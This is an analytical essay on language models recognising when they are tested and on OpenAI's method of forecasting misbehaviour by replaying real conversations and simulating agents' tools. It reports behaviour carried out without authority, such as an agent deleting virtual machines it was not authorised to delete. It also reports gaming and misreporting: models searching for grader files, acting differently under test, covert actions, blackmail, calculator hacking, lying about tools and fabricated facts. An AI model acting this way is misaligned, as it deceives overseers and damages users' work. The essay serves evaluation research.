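Metagaming seems to be partly a product of training. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog reports that it increased in o3 and newer models during training aimed only at capability, and that the increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games. Developers reward a model in training for output that a grader approves, so it is unsurprising that the model learns to think about the grader. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that searched for files with names like grader.py during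 tests. It reports evaluation awareness of 1–2 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent in an experimental model. Evaluation awareness has continued to rise. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of it than in GPT-6 Astra.

Other developers have begun to check whether their tests look artificial by measuring how often a model says it is being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam says this in safety evaluations and in real use. The rates were similar except in tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. In those tests, Beam sometimes said that the user was attempting a jailbreak, and the report suggests that saying so may help it resist.

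The same report warns that a model that never mentions a test may still have recognised one. Anthropic concedes in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

### Noticing a test and acting on it

A model could recognise every test and still behave as it otherwise would. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises two relevant studies. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test.

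Other results, however, suggest that a model may behave worse in real use than in a test. In one version of the agentic misalignment study, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real or a test. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it decided the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of the runs in which it decided the situation was a test. The model sorted the runs itself, so whatever made a run seem like a test might also have made blackmail less likely. The comparison therefore does not prove that the model's belief changed its behaviour.

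Testing whether a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested requires changing that belief and keeping everything else the same. Apollo Research and OpenAI tried this in 2025, during a study of training against scheming. They measured covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. They trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against deception before acting. Across more than 180 test environments, covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

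The training reduced covert actions about thirtyfold. However, The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that it also made the models mention more often that they might be in a test. Covert actions became more frequent when the researchers removed these remarks from the chain of thought, and less frequent when they added them. Some of the improvement therefore probably occurred because the models suspected they were being tested. OpenAI says that this awareness may confound the results.

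Changing the written reasoning does not rule out that the model has detected the test without writing that down. Researchers can instead look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversation, then suppress that pattern to see whether the model behaves differently. Suppression made some misconduct more frequent in experiments that Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

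It repeated them for a later model, apparently Claude Opus 4.6. According to a system card passage quoted by a commenter in the forum thread *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, suppressing one such pattern moderately increased misaligned behaviour during automated audits and made the model mention tests less often. Other patterns, and random ones that Anthropic used as a control, had much smaller effects. The control matters because interfering with a model's internals could make it behave oddly for reasons unrelated to tests.

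With its awareness of being tested suppressed, the new model misbehaved more than Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but less than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The older models were audited without this suppression. If awareness improved their scores too, the comparison doesn't show which model would behave best with real users.

Hua and colleagues tested the method on a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test, so they knew in advance how it behaved outside tests. By adjusting its internal activity, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. This shows that the technique can work on a deliberately trained habit, but it is harder to say whether it removes all the awareness from a model that acquired it in ordinary training. The technique also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack. According to *Evaluation Awareness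 in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined in 2026 to assess the alignment of a new Anthropic model because the model voiced evaluation awareness so often.

Telling a model what kind of conduct is being tested can also change its behaviour, without any elaborate scheming on the model's part. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) asked 20 models to judge whether starting a war was acceptable. All 20 were less willing to accept war when the prompt said that this was an alignment test. For nine of them, civilian victims replaced the chance of success as the most important factor. Real tests rarely state their purpose so plainly, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect is when a model has to guess.

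### Models that behaved worse in the test

The most direct comparison with real work found that tests make models look worse than they are, although the evidence above suggests the opposite. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI published the comparison on 3 November 2026, and Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the main figures. Hsu and Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings they came across while working, then found comparable situations in anonymised records of real work with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

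All six models respected warnings more often in real work than in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their outputs also mentioned the idea of being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of cases in real work.

The models' behaviour seems to have depended on what they thought the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that the tester wanted to see whether it would respect warnings, it did so 61.3 per cent of the time. When a model guessed instead that it was being tested on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, it respected the warnings only 22.8 per cent of the time, against 46.1 per cent overall. A model that suspects an injection presumably ignores the warning as bait, believing that this is the right answer.

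The explanation is plausible but not proven. Hsu and Arnesen did not assign the guesses, so a clearly worded warning might have produced both a correct guess and good behaviour. They also acknowledge that the test cases only approximately match real ones and that six models are a small sample. An experiment that randomly varied whether models were told the test's purpose would give stronger evidence.

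Still, the study is valuable because it compares a scripted test with real use. It confirms that such a test can rank models, since OpenAI reports that those with higher test scores also tended to do better in real work. But developers can't reliably predict a model's real performance by adding a fixed number of points to its test score, because the six models did between 10 and 37 points better in real work than in the test. A new model that scored 50 per cent in the test could score anywhere from 60 to 87 per cent in real work, even if its gap falls within that range.

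A model might also behave worse in a test for other reasons. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of evaluation awareness, points out that a model may do something harmful because it has worked out that actions in a simulation have no consequences. A person playing a video game drives through red lights for the same reason. Preoccupation with a test can also cause real damage. Business Standard reports that during the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models became focused on solving a cybersecurity evaluation and tried to access information about it.

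A model may act recklessly if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, which leads the tester to overestimate misconduct, or act well if it thinks somebody is examining its alignment, which leads the tester to underestimate it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) distinguishes between these two beliefs in examining a July 2026 security incident at UK AISI that involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. The investigators used Petri to put several models into simulated environments.

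In a majority of their runs, most of the models considered whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. They often stated in one part of a transcript that a service was real and in another part that it was simulated. Every model except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that a service was real than that it was simulated. A yes-or-no answer to whether a model "knew" a service was simulated can therefore be misleading. A model may act while believing one thing and write the opposite ten steps later, and only what it believed when it acted can explain the action.

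### Stress tests and forecasts

Defenders of scripted tests reply that the tests were never meant as forecasts. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic said that its simulated tests examined difficult or high-stakes situations "rather than ordinary use cases", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. The tests were meant to catch behaviour that ordinary testing with real users would be less likely to reveal. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) similarly describes traditional tests as a way to stress known risks and compare models under controlled conditions. Williams and colleagues, who want to replace such tests for estimating how often a behaviour occurs, still call them crucial for stress-testing and for rare, severe failures.

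Stress tests seem useful even if they don't predict how often a model will fail in real use, just as crash tests are useful without predicting how many drivers will crash. Unlike a car, however, a model may recognise that it is being tested. If it behaves well for that reason, the tester learns little about how it would behave in a real emergency, which is what a stress test is meant to show. If it behaves badly because it treats the test as having no real consequences, the failure is less alarming than it looks, though it still proves that the model can produce the behaviour. Beyond that, evaluation awareness is as much a problem for stress tests as for forecasts.

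Developers have responded mainly by making tests more realistic. According to Business Standard, Anthropic now starts some scenarios from real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. Ivanov says his tests for scheming are indistinguishable from production data, though he is assessing his own method. OpenAI expects this work to be ongoing, because an environment that seems real to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. A developer that reuses an old test on a new model may therefore record a change in behaviour that only reflects the new model's ability to recognise the test.

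OpenAI's December post treats scripted tests, observation during training and real work, and adversarial audits as three kinds of evidence. Observation avoids most of the artificial cues, but monitors miss some misconduct, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and safeguards that block a bad action prevent researchers from seeing where it would have led. Adversarial audits can uncover failures too rare or too dangerous to wait for in real use, but they don't show how often those failures would happen there.

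According to the post, replaying real conversations is a way to compare models on the same realistic tasks, but evaluation awareness affects replays too. The user's messages are real, but when the new model calls a tool, another model may have to make up the result, and an inconsistency can reveal that the setting is artificial. This hardly showed in the GPT-5.2 measurements, where the detector flagged simulated chats no more often than real ones. But an agent working on a large codebase may call tools hundreds of times, and each made-up result gives it another chance to notice that the setting is artificial.

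## How accurate are forecasts made by replaying real conversations?

A developer can replay real conversations through a new model to predict how often it will misbehave, then check that prediction after release. Scripted tests don't provide such a prediction. In the one large trial so far, the predictions were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5. They picked up several large changes that OpenAI's usual tests missed. On the main score, though, they did no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one.

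### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method is called deployment simulation, and Williams and colleagues carry it out in seven steps:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the old model, after software has removed names and other identifying details.
2. They keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages and discard everything after it, including the old model's reply.
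3. The new model writes its own reply to that message, in surroundings as close as possible to the real product.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
5. The researchers add anything important to their list and settle the grader's instructions for each category. They don't change these again.
6. The share of new replies that the grader flags becomes the forecast.
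7. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

Suppose somebody asked GPT-5.2 to plan a weekend in Lisbon and later asked whether a certain museum opens on Mondays. GPT-5.4 receives the conversation through that question, including GPT-5.2's earlier suggestions, and answers it. If its web search fails and it makes up the opening hours, the grader for "lying about tools" should flag the reply.

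Unlike a scripted test, a random sample of real conversations reflects how often each situation arises. Nobody has to write the prompts, so a developer can cover more situations by replaying more conversations. The replays also seem to avoid most of the cues a model could use to distinguish a test from real use.

Williams and two colleagues at OpenAI had described a forerunner, called "production evaluations", in December 2025. OpenAI then piloted the method before releasing GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says the earlier work could predict whether a rate of misbehaviour would increase very significantly, despite the difficulty of reproducing real conditions.

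### Four releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour

The trial covered the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason in writing before they answer. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 from each of the first three models and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. They forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour for each of the three changes from one model to the next, making 60 forecasts in total.

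Eleven of the categories concern harmful content, such as hate, harassment or replies that encourage a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern honesty. They include claiming to have finished an unfinished task, hiding uncertainty, and "fabricated facts", where the model presents something as true although its reasoning indicates that it isn't. GPT-5 Thinking graded the final reply in each conversation, and for these nine categories it also read the reasoning behind the reply.

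The sample leaves out much of what people do with OpenAI's models. It includes only ChatGPT users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and excludes business customers on the Enterprise plan, software that calls the models directly, the programming tool Codex, and any conversation with a file attached. People who want a long contract summarised will probably attach it, so the trial can't measure how often a model misreports the contents of such documents.

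The researchers compared their forecasts with two simpler ones. The first, "no change", reuses the rate observed for the previous model. The second comes from Challenging Prompts, the test OpenAI already used for its system cards and launch decisions. OpenAI builds this test from real conversations in which its existing models replied poorly, and warns that the failure rates don't represent average traffic. The test covers only nine of the harmful-content categories.

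Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when the real rates already existed. For GPT-5.4 they preregistered their claims, publicly filing the predictions and statistical tests before looking at the results. They claimed that the forecasts would beat "no change", that they would beat Challenging Prompts, and that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur more than about three times per 100,000 replies. The audit after release was consistent with the third claim, assuming it detects anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

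### Calling the direction of a change

The result that OpenAI publicises most is how often the forecasts got the direction of change right. Both methods can be scored in 27 cases, covering nine categories across three changeovers. Williams and colleagues report that the simulation was right in 20 of them and Challenging Prompts in 16. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right 12 times and Challenging Prompts 7. For large changes across all 20 categories, including those that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, the simulation was right 84 per cent of the time.

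The gap between 12 and 7 depends heavily on extremism. Challenging Prompts recorded no extremism failures for any of the four models, so it predicted no change at any of the three changeovers, and the researchers counted each as a miss. This is fair in the sense that a test every model passes is useless for predicting changes, but such a miss is different from a wrong prediction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 large changes and Challenging Prompts in 7. Across all 24 remaining cases, the two were nearly equal, with the simulation right in 17 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

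Only four of the 13 large changes involve GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right. The other nine come from the retrospective analyses. Williams and colleagues nevertheless attribute the 92 per cent to their GPT-5.4 study in a forum version of the paper.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. A developer can only pick out the cases where the forecast suggests a large change, and the forecasts did less well in those cases. Eight of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's observed rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and in five of those eight the rate moved in the direction forecast.

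In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the forecast was well below the old rate, but the real rate rose. This kind of mistake is more dangerous because a forecast of improvement gives a developer no reason to look further. But the only large rise that the simulation predicted for GPT-5.4 did happen. The model's predecessor lied about tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 198 and the observed rate was 207. A developer who saw that forecast before launch would have had good reason to delay.

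The published direction calls make the method look slightly more accurate than this comparison does, because Williams and colleagues compare the new model's simulated rate with the old model's simulated rate rather than its real rate. That is a sensible choice, because if the simulation always underestimates the rate in some category, both numbers are low and the predicted direction is still right.

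Harassment seems to be such a category. The forecasts were too low by a factor of 1.8 for GPT-5.1, 1.9 for GPT-5.2 and 1.7 for GPT-5.4. Correcting the GPT-5.4 forecast by the average of the first two errors would have raised it from 36.5 to 68 per 100,000, and the observed rate was 63.4. The same correction would not have helped with hate, because that forecast was too low for GPT-5.1, too high for GPT-5.2 and too low again for GPT-5.4.

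### Why the main test failed

Across all 60 forecasts, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the rates range from less than 1 to more than 300 per 100,000, so anyone who knows roughly which kinds of misbehaviour are common will get a high correlation. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the observed rates, and GPT-5.2's old rates have one of about 0.87.

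The same goes for the typical size of the error. OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5 for the forecasts as a whole. For GPT-5.4, the median is about 1.5 for both the forecasts and the old rates. The old rates were never wrong by much more than a factor of 5, but the worst forecast was wrong by a factor of 21.

For the preregistered test, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real outcome (the negative log-likelihood) and subtracted the score of "no change". With $f$ for the forecast, $b$ for the previous model's rate and $o$ for the observed rate, all per 100,000 replies, the difference for rare events is very nearly

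$$d = (f-b) - o\,\ln\frac{f}{b}$$

A negative $d$ means that the forecast did better than the baseline. When the forecast is above the baseline, the first part is a penalty for predicting more bad replies, and the second is a credit for each bad reply that occurred. When the forecast is below the baseline, the first part becomes a credit and the second a penalty.

For hate, GPT-5.2's rate was 17.9, the forecast was 25.1, and users of GPT-5.4 encountered a rate of 39.0. The forecast was higher than the baseline, which adds 7.2 to $d$, and the term $39.0 \times \ln(25.1/17.9)$ subtracts 13.2, so $d$ is −6.0. The forecast correctly predicted an increase but was too low by a factor of 1.6, compared with 2.2 for "no change".

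For fabricated facts, the old rate was 267.7, the forecast was 127.2 and the observed rate was 322.3. Forecasting a lower rate subtracts 140.5 from $d$, but the fabrications that the forecast made look unlikely add about 240, so $d$ is roughly +99. The forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.5, while predicting no change would have been wrong by a factor of only 1.2. This loss is more than 16 times the size of the gain on hate, mainly because fabricated facts are so much more common.

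The eight categories that moved the total most, with exact scores, are these:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 rate | Forecast | Observed | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | −10.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | −6.0 |
| Claiming to have had real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | +6.4 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | +7.6 |
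| Hiding uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | +13.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +99.6 |

The other 12 categories add up to only about −6, and the total is +64.6 in favour of "no change". The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but the test uses the average, which depends largely on three categories.

The researchers tested whether such an average could be luck. If the two methods were equally good, each of the 20 differences could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The researchers checked all of the roughly one million possible combinations of signs, and 66 per cent were at least as favourable to the simulation as the real result ($p = 0.66$). The threshold was 5 per cent, so the result did not support the claim that the simulation beat "no change".

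Williams and colleagues attribute the failure to GPT-5.4 misbehaving about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, and to a fixed bias in the simulation that is most visible where little else changes. The forecast was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. Some of this contrast is automatic, because the old rate is by definition off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less than that in the second.

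The simulation can still be useful even though it was less accurate on average than a forecast of "no change", because a "no change" forecast can never warn of a change. A developer could also use both forecasts and plan for whichever is higher. For GPT-5.4, this would have greatly reduced the two worst misses and kept the warning about tools. But such a rule is easy to invent after seeing the results, so someone would have to test it on a later model.

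### The forecasts before and after revision

When OpenAI released GPT-5.4, it had different numbers from the ones discussed so far. Williams and colleagues first registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026. They say this was before the release, although the dates of their measurement period imply a release on 5 March; time zones may explain the discrepancy. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The real rates therefore can't have influenced the new forecasts, but the team didn't make those forecasts entirely before release.

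After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes that had made their method look better. A programming error had affected the rates estimated from Challenging Prompts, and they had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. With 74 as the old rate, a prediction of "no change" would have been wrong by a factor of 4.4, and the forecast would have been more accurate than "no change" in the row where it is actually less accurate by the widest margin.

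| Stage | Against "no change" | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March | better in 11 of 20, $p = 0.64$ | better in 7 of 9, $p = 0.13$ |
| Revised 20 April | better in 12 of 20, $p = 0.20$ | better in 8 of 9, $p = 0.006$ |
| After the corrections | better in 11 of 20, $p = 0.66$ | better in 6 of 9, $p = 0.047$ |

The simulation didn't convincingly beat a forecast of "no change" at any stage. Its advantage over Challenging Prompts looked strong in April but barely held after the researchers corrected the inputs. They say the final result shouldn't count as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts, the only ones registered around the time of the release, didn't beat either baseline by the usual standard.

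Challenging Prompts was also a weak baseline on this measure, because it wasn't designed to produce rates. To get a rate from it, the researchers used the three earlier models to fit a line for each category relating test scores to real rates on logarithmic scales, then read off the value for GPT-5.4. Three points are very few for fitting a line. GPT-5.4 made no mistakes on the prompts about non-violent crime, so the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4.

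Test scores can also change. In March, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 had failed 16 per cent of the prompts about non-violent crime. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave a figure of 1 per cent for the same model. OpenAI says it takes these values from the latest version of each model and that they vary somewhat. It also found that GPT-5.5's poor score on hate came from requests to translate offensive text, which OpenAI's policies allow.

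The GPT-5.4 system card, dated 5 March, contains the launch forecasts for the 11 harmful-content categories. OpenAI gives them as percentages of acceptable replies, and subtracting from 100 turns them into rates. A few can stand for the rest:

| Per 100,000 replies | Forecast at launch | Revised forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 20.1 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 46.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
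| Sexual content | 47.1 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 9.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 22.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

At launch, OpenAI expected the rate of hate to fall from 27.1 to 20.1, but later measurements showed that it had more than doubled. In 7 of the 11 categories, the observed rate moved in the opposite direction from the launch forecast. It was above the forecast in 10 of the 11. OpenAI had expected real users to see fewer bad replies than forecast, because the forecasts left out filters and other safeguards. The company took the results as a sign that the release was "unlikely to produce very significant increases" in misbehaviour.

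This comparison is rough. The launch document gives GPT-5.2's rate for hate as 27.1 and the later paper gives it as 17.9, so something about the measurement changed. Some of the predicted changes were small enough to be due to chance, and the system card doesn't state whether its figures match those registered the next day. Still, the system card's figures are what OpenAI expected when it released the model, and they were less accurate than the figures it later publicised. The revised forecasts were closer to the observed rate in 8 of the 11 categories, which suggests that making the simulation more realistic was worthwhile.

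OpenAI's June announcement calls the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered but doesn't mention that the team revised them or that a test failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeats the 92 and 54 per cent figures under the heading "A prediction method that held up" and also leaves out the failed test.

### Calculator hacking

The best evidence for the automated audit and the worst single forecast both concern calculator hacking, which OpenAI classes as a form of reward hacking. GPT-5.1 had learned to open its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. This was the most common form of misalignment in GPT-5.1 and the only significant new misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT across these releases.

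The researchers' audit found the behaviour in simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, and they conclude that it would have done so before the release. Replaying old public chats also produces the behaviour, at a similar rate to real use, according to Sheahan and Carroll. This is encouraging because the old chats contained no examples of it, so it must have come from the new model. But the team already knew what to look for, and the behaviour was common. We can infer little from one such success about how well the audit would detect something rarer or stranger, and the researchers call the evidence limited.

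The simulation badly mispredicted how often calculator hacking would occur in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2 had done it 11.0 times per 100,000 replies, and the simulation forecast a rate of 1.7 for GPT-5.4. The observed rate was 35.2, about three times GPT-5.2's rate. A developer relying on the forecast would have wrongly believed that the problem was nearly solved.

### Wrong surroundings or different users?

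To test whether such errors came from the simulated surroundings or from changes in what users typed, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 had its own conversations, then replayed them through the same model. Because the model and the users' messages are the same, any difference between the replayed and observed rates must come from the surroundings or from chance. The difference between the rates from replaying GPT-5.2's conversations and GPT-5.4's shows the effect of changes in users' messages.

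If $F$ is the forecast, $S$ the rate when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations, and $O$ the observed rate, then

$$\frac{F}{O} = \frac{F}{S} \times \frac{S}{O}$$

The first fraction on the right is the error from changed inputs, and the second is the error from the surroundings. The two errors can partly cancel. Suppose the old conversations multiply the forecast rate by 1.6 and the surroundings halve it. The forecast is then 0.8 of the true rate, which is too low by a factor of 1.25. A developer who fixed only the surroundings would increase the error to a factor of 1.6.

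The worst forecasts were wrong mostly because the replays didn't accurately reproduce the model's surroundings. If they had done so perfectly, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the replies with different software from what ChatGPT uses, a problem it says it has since fixed. That would fit calculator hacking, which can occur only when the model uses its browser tool in the usual way.

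Simulated and real use may also differ in how often tools fail. Someone who appears to be on Williams and colleagues' team suggests, in a reply under their forum post, that models talk about being tested when a tool returns an error, and that this explains why they did so less often in the simulation than in real use. If simulated tools fail less often than real ones, the simulation will also miss any misbehaviour that follows a failure.

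OpenAI regards it as good news that the surroundings are the main source of error, since a company can improve its own software more easily than it can predict its users. For anyone judging the forecasts, the news is only moderately good, because the claim that better surroundings would cut the largest error to 2.5 is based on the same data used to find the problem. A forecast for a later model, made with the repaired software and scored in public, would settle whether that claim is right.

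Replaying a single reply might also hide some errors. The earlier part of the conversation always comes from the old model, so the new model never has to respond to a user it has been encouraging for an hour. The researchers tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. But emotional reliance, where the model encourages an unhealthy dependence on itself, occurred three times as often as forecast. This behaviour is likely to build up over a conversation, though the trial doesn't show whether that caused the underestimate.

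The errors from changed inputs were fairly small in this trial, but the four models were closely related, and people used them through much the same product over eight months. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would remain accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do. For example, conversations from before a chatbot could book flights would not include requests to change a booking it had made.

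### Rates that change while the model stays the same

The observed rates moved from week to week within a single release, so there is no single rate to compare a forecast with. For the typical category, this movement was larger than the difference between one release and the next. Changing the model mattered more only among the categories that varied most. The researchers left out weeks with unusually small samples, so small samples shouldn't be the main cause of the movement. They also left out GPT-5.4, whose data covered too short a period.

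Part of the movement probably came from OpenAI, which changed the system prompt and made other adjustments while the models were in use. Some must also have come from users, whose requests change with school terms and the news, but the trial can't separate the two causes.

The researchers measured GPT-5.4 only from the 7th to the 21st day after release, which limits what any of the scores can show. A forecast that was right for those two weeks might have been wrong two months later. The old rate also varies over time. The figure used here comes from GPT-5.2 conversations between 11 December and 31 January, a period that includes the Christmas holidays and ended nearly six weeks before the measurements of GPT-5.4 began.

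The forecast used the same older conversations. The team had chosen long sampling periods, hoping to even out seasonal changes, but later concluded that the most recent conversations might have worked better. Switching to those would be easy, but it might improve the "no change" forecast as much as it improves the simulation.

### A developer marking its own work

OpenAI designed the method, built the models, owns the conversations and supplied the grader. Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the study or published a detailed critique, and outsiders can't repeat it exactly without the private conversations. The researchers did publish a failed test and two corrections that weakened their own case, so selective reporting within the paper is less of a worry. It is harder to know whether other developers would get similar results, because none has published a comparable trial.

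The grader is the part an outsider would most want to check, because a consistent fault in it would not show up as a forecasting error. For the honesty categories, the grader relies on the model's written reasoning, so a model that stopped writing down its doubts would appear to fabricate fewer facts. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer is less able to tell what the model is up to from its reasoning and actions. If that continues, forecasts of dishonesty could appear more accurate even as the grader detects less of it.

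OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, replaying conversations with GPT-5.4. This time it also published a comparison of GPT-5.4's real and simulated rates before the release, so readers could see how much error the simulated setting introduced. OpenAI called the method "still experimental" and said its estimates sometimes had significant biases. It forecast a rise in fabricated facts, but suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms in that category and said it would investigate. It forecast a harassment rate of about 56 per 100,000. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published GPT-5.5's actual rates after release.

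## Can the behaviour of AI agents be forecast, and can outsiders check the forecasts?

A developer can forecast a chatbot's behaviour using little more than old conversations and the new model. Agents are harder to forecast because much of what they read comes from the computers they work on. For example, a programming agent may open a file, run a test, read the error message, edit the file and run the test again.

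The record of an old run contains replies only to the calls that the old model made. If the new model looks for a settings file in a different folder, the record does not show what it would have found there. After a few such departures, the record is of little use. To replay the run exactly, the developer would have to rebuild every file, database and outside service as it stood at the time, which is often infeasible.

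Running the unreleased model on the real systems would avoid the rebuilding, but it could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast, as the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal showed.

### Simulated tools

Williams and colleagues instead use a second model to play the part of the tools. When the agent tries to run a command, this simulator writes what the computer would probably have returned. A simulator that sees only the agent's side has to guess a great deal, so they gave it four aids:

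1. **The original run.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, and it can adapt the old result for a similar call. This also preserves failures, such as a service that was briefly down. That matters because agents often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly. The record helps less as the new model's path diverges from the old one's.
2. **The code as it stood.** The simulator gets a copy of the project from the time of the original run, inside a closed environment. It can run many commands there and return the true results.
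3. **A store of past tool replies.** These come from other conversations and show what a particular tool's output normally looks like.
4. **Read-only network access.** The simulator can look things up in online services without changing them. It presumably sees each service as it is today, which may differ from how it was during the original run.

They tested the simulator on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, sampled at random from the runs for which they had the complete code. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 replaced it in the simulation. They then gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 the shared beginning of each run and two endings in random order, and had it identify the real ending.

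Without the aids, the judge picked the simulated ending over the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. With all four aids, it picked the simulated ending 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If we assume that the judge either recognises the real ending or guesses, it recognised about 77 per cent of the real endings without the aids and 1 per cent with them.

That result partly reflects tuning against a single judge model. The researchers had agents revise the instructions for the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds. OpenAI later used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the judge. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 42 per cent of the time in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and 42.6 per cent in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). On the same assumption, it recognised roughly 15 per cent of the real endings. Both the agents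 and the judge had changed, so it's hard to say why the simulations became easier to spot.

### Why a convincing simulation can still forecast badly

The judge's score is an average over all runs, and severe misbehaviour happens in very few of them. In one of OpenAI's simulations, a monitoring model flagged severe misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol in about one task in 740. A simulator might handle ordinary commands perfectly but never leave a forgotten password where the agent could find it. It would fool the judge nearly every time, but the forecast for stolen passwords would be zero. Conversely, a wrongly formatted date might let the judge identify a simulation without affecting what the agent does.

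The agent's suspicions also matter more than the judge's. On the tasks OpenAI used to simulate GPT-6 Astra, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original work. OpenAI considers the judge's score more informative than this comparison because several models had done the original work. That's reasonable, but Astra still suspected a test in almost one in ten runs that were supposed to look like ordinary work. OpenAI also reports that metagaming was about equally common in real and simulated work, which is somewhat reassuring.

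A better test of the simulator is to check whether it reproduces known rates of misbehaviour. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4, the rates in each category were similar to those in real internal use. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the simulator can forecast the behaviour of a model that nobody has used yet.

In the closest thing to such a test, OpenAI replayed internal coding work with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would misbehave at this level more often than GPT-5.5. In one real case, a user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and may have destroyed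 unsaved work on one of them.

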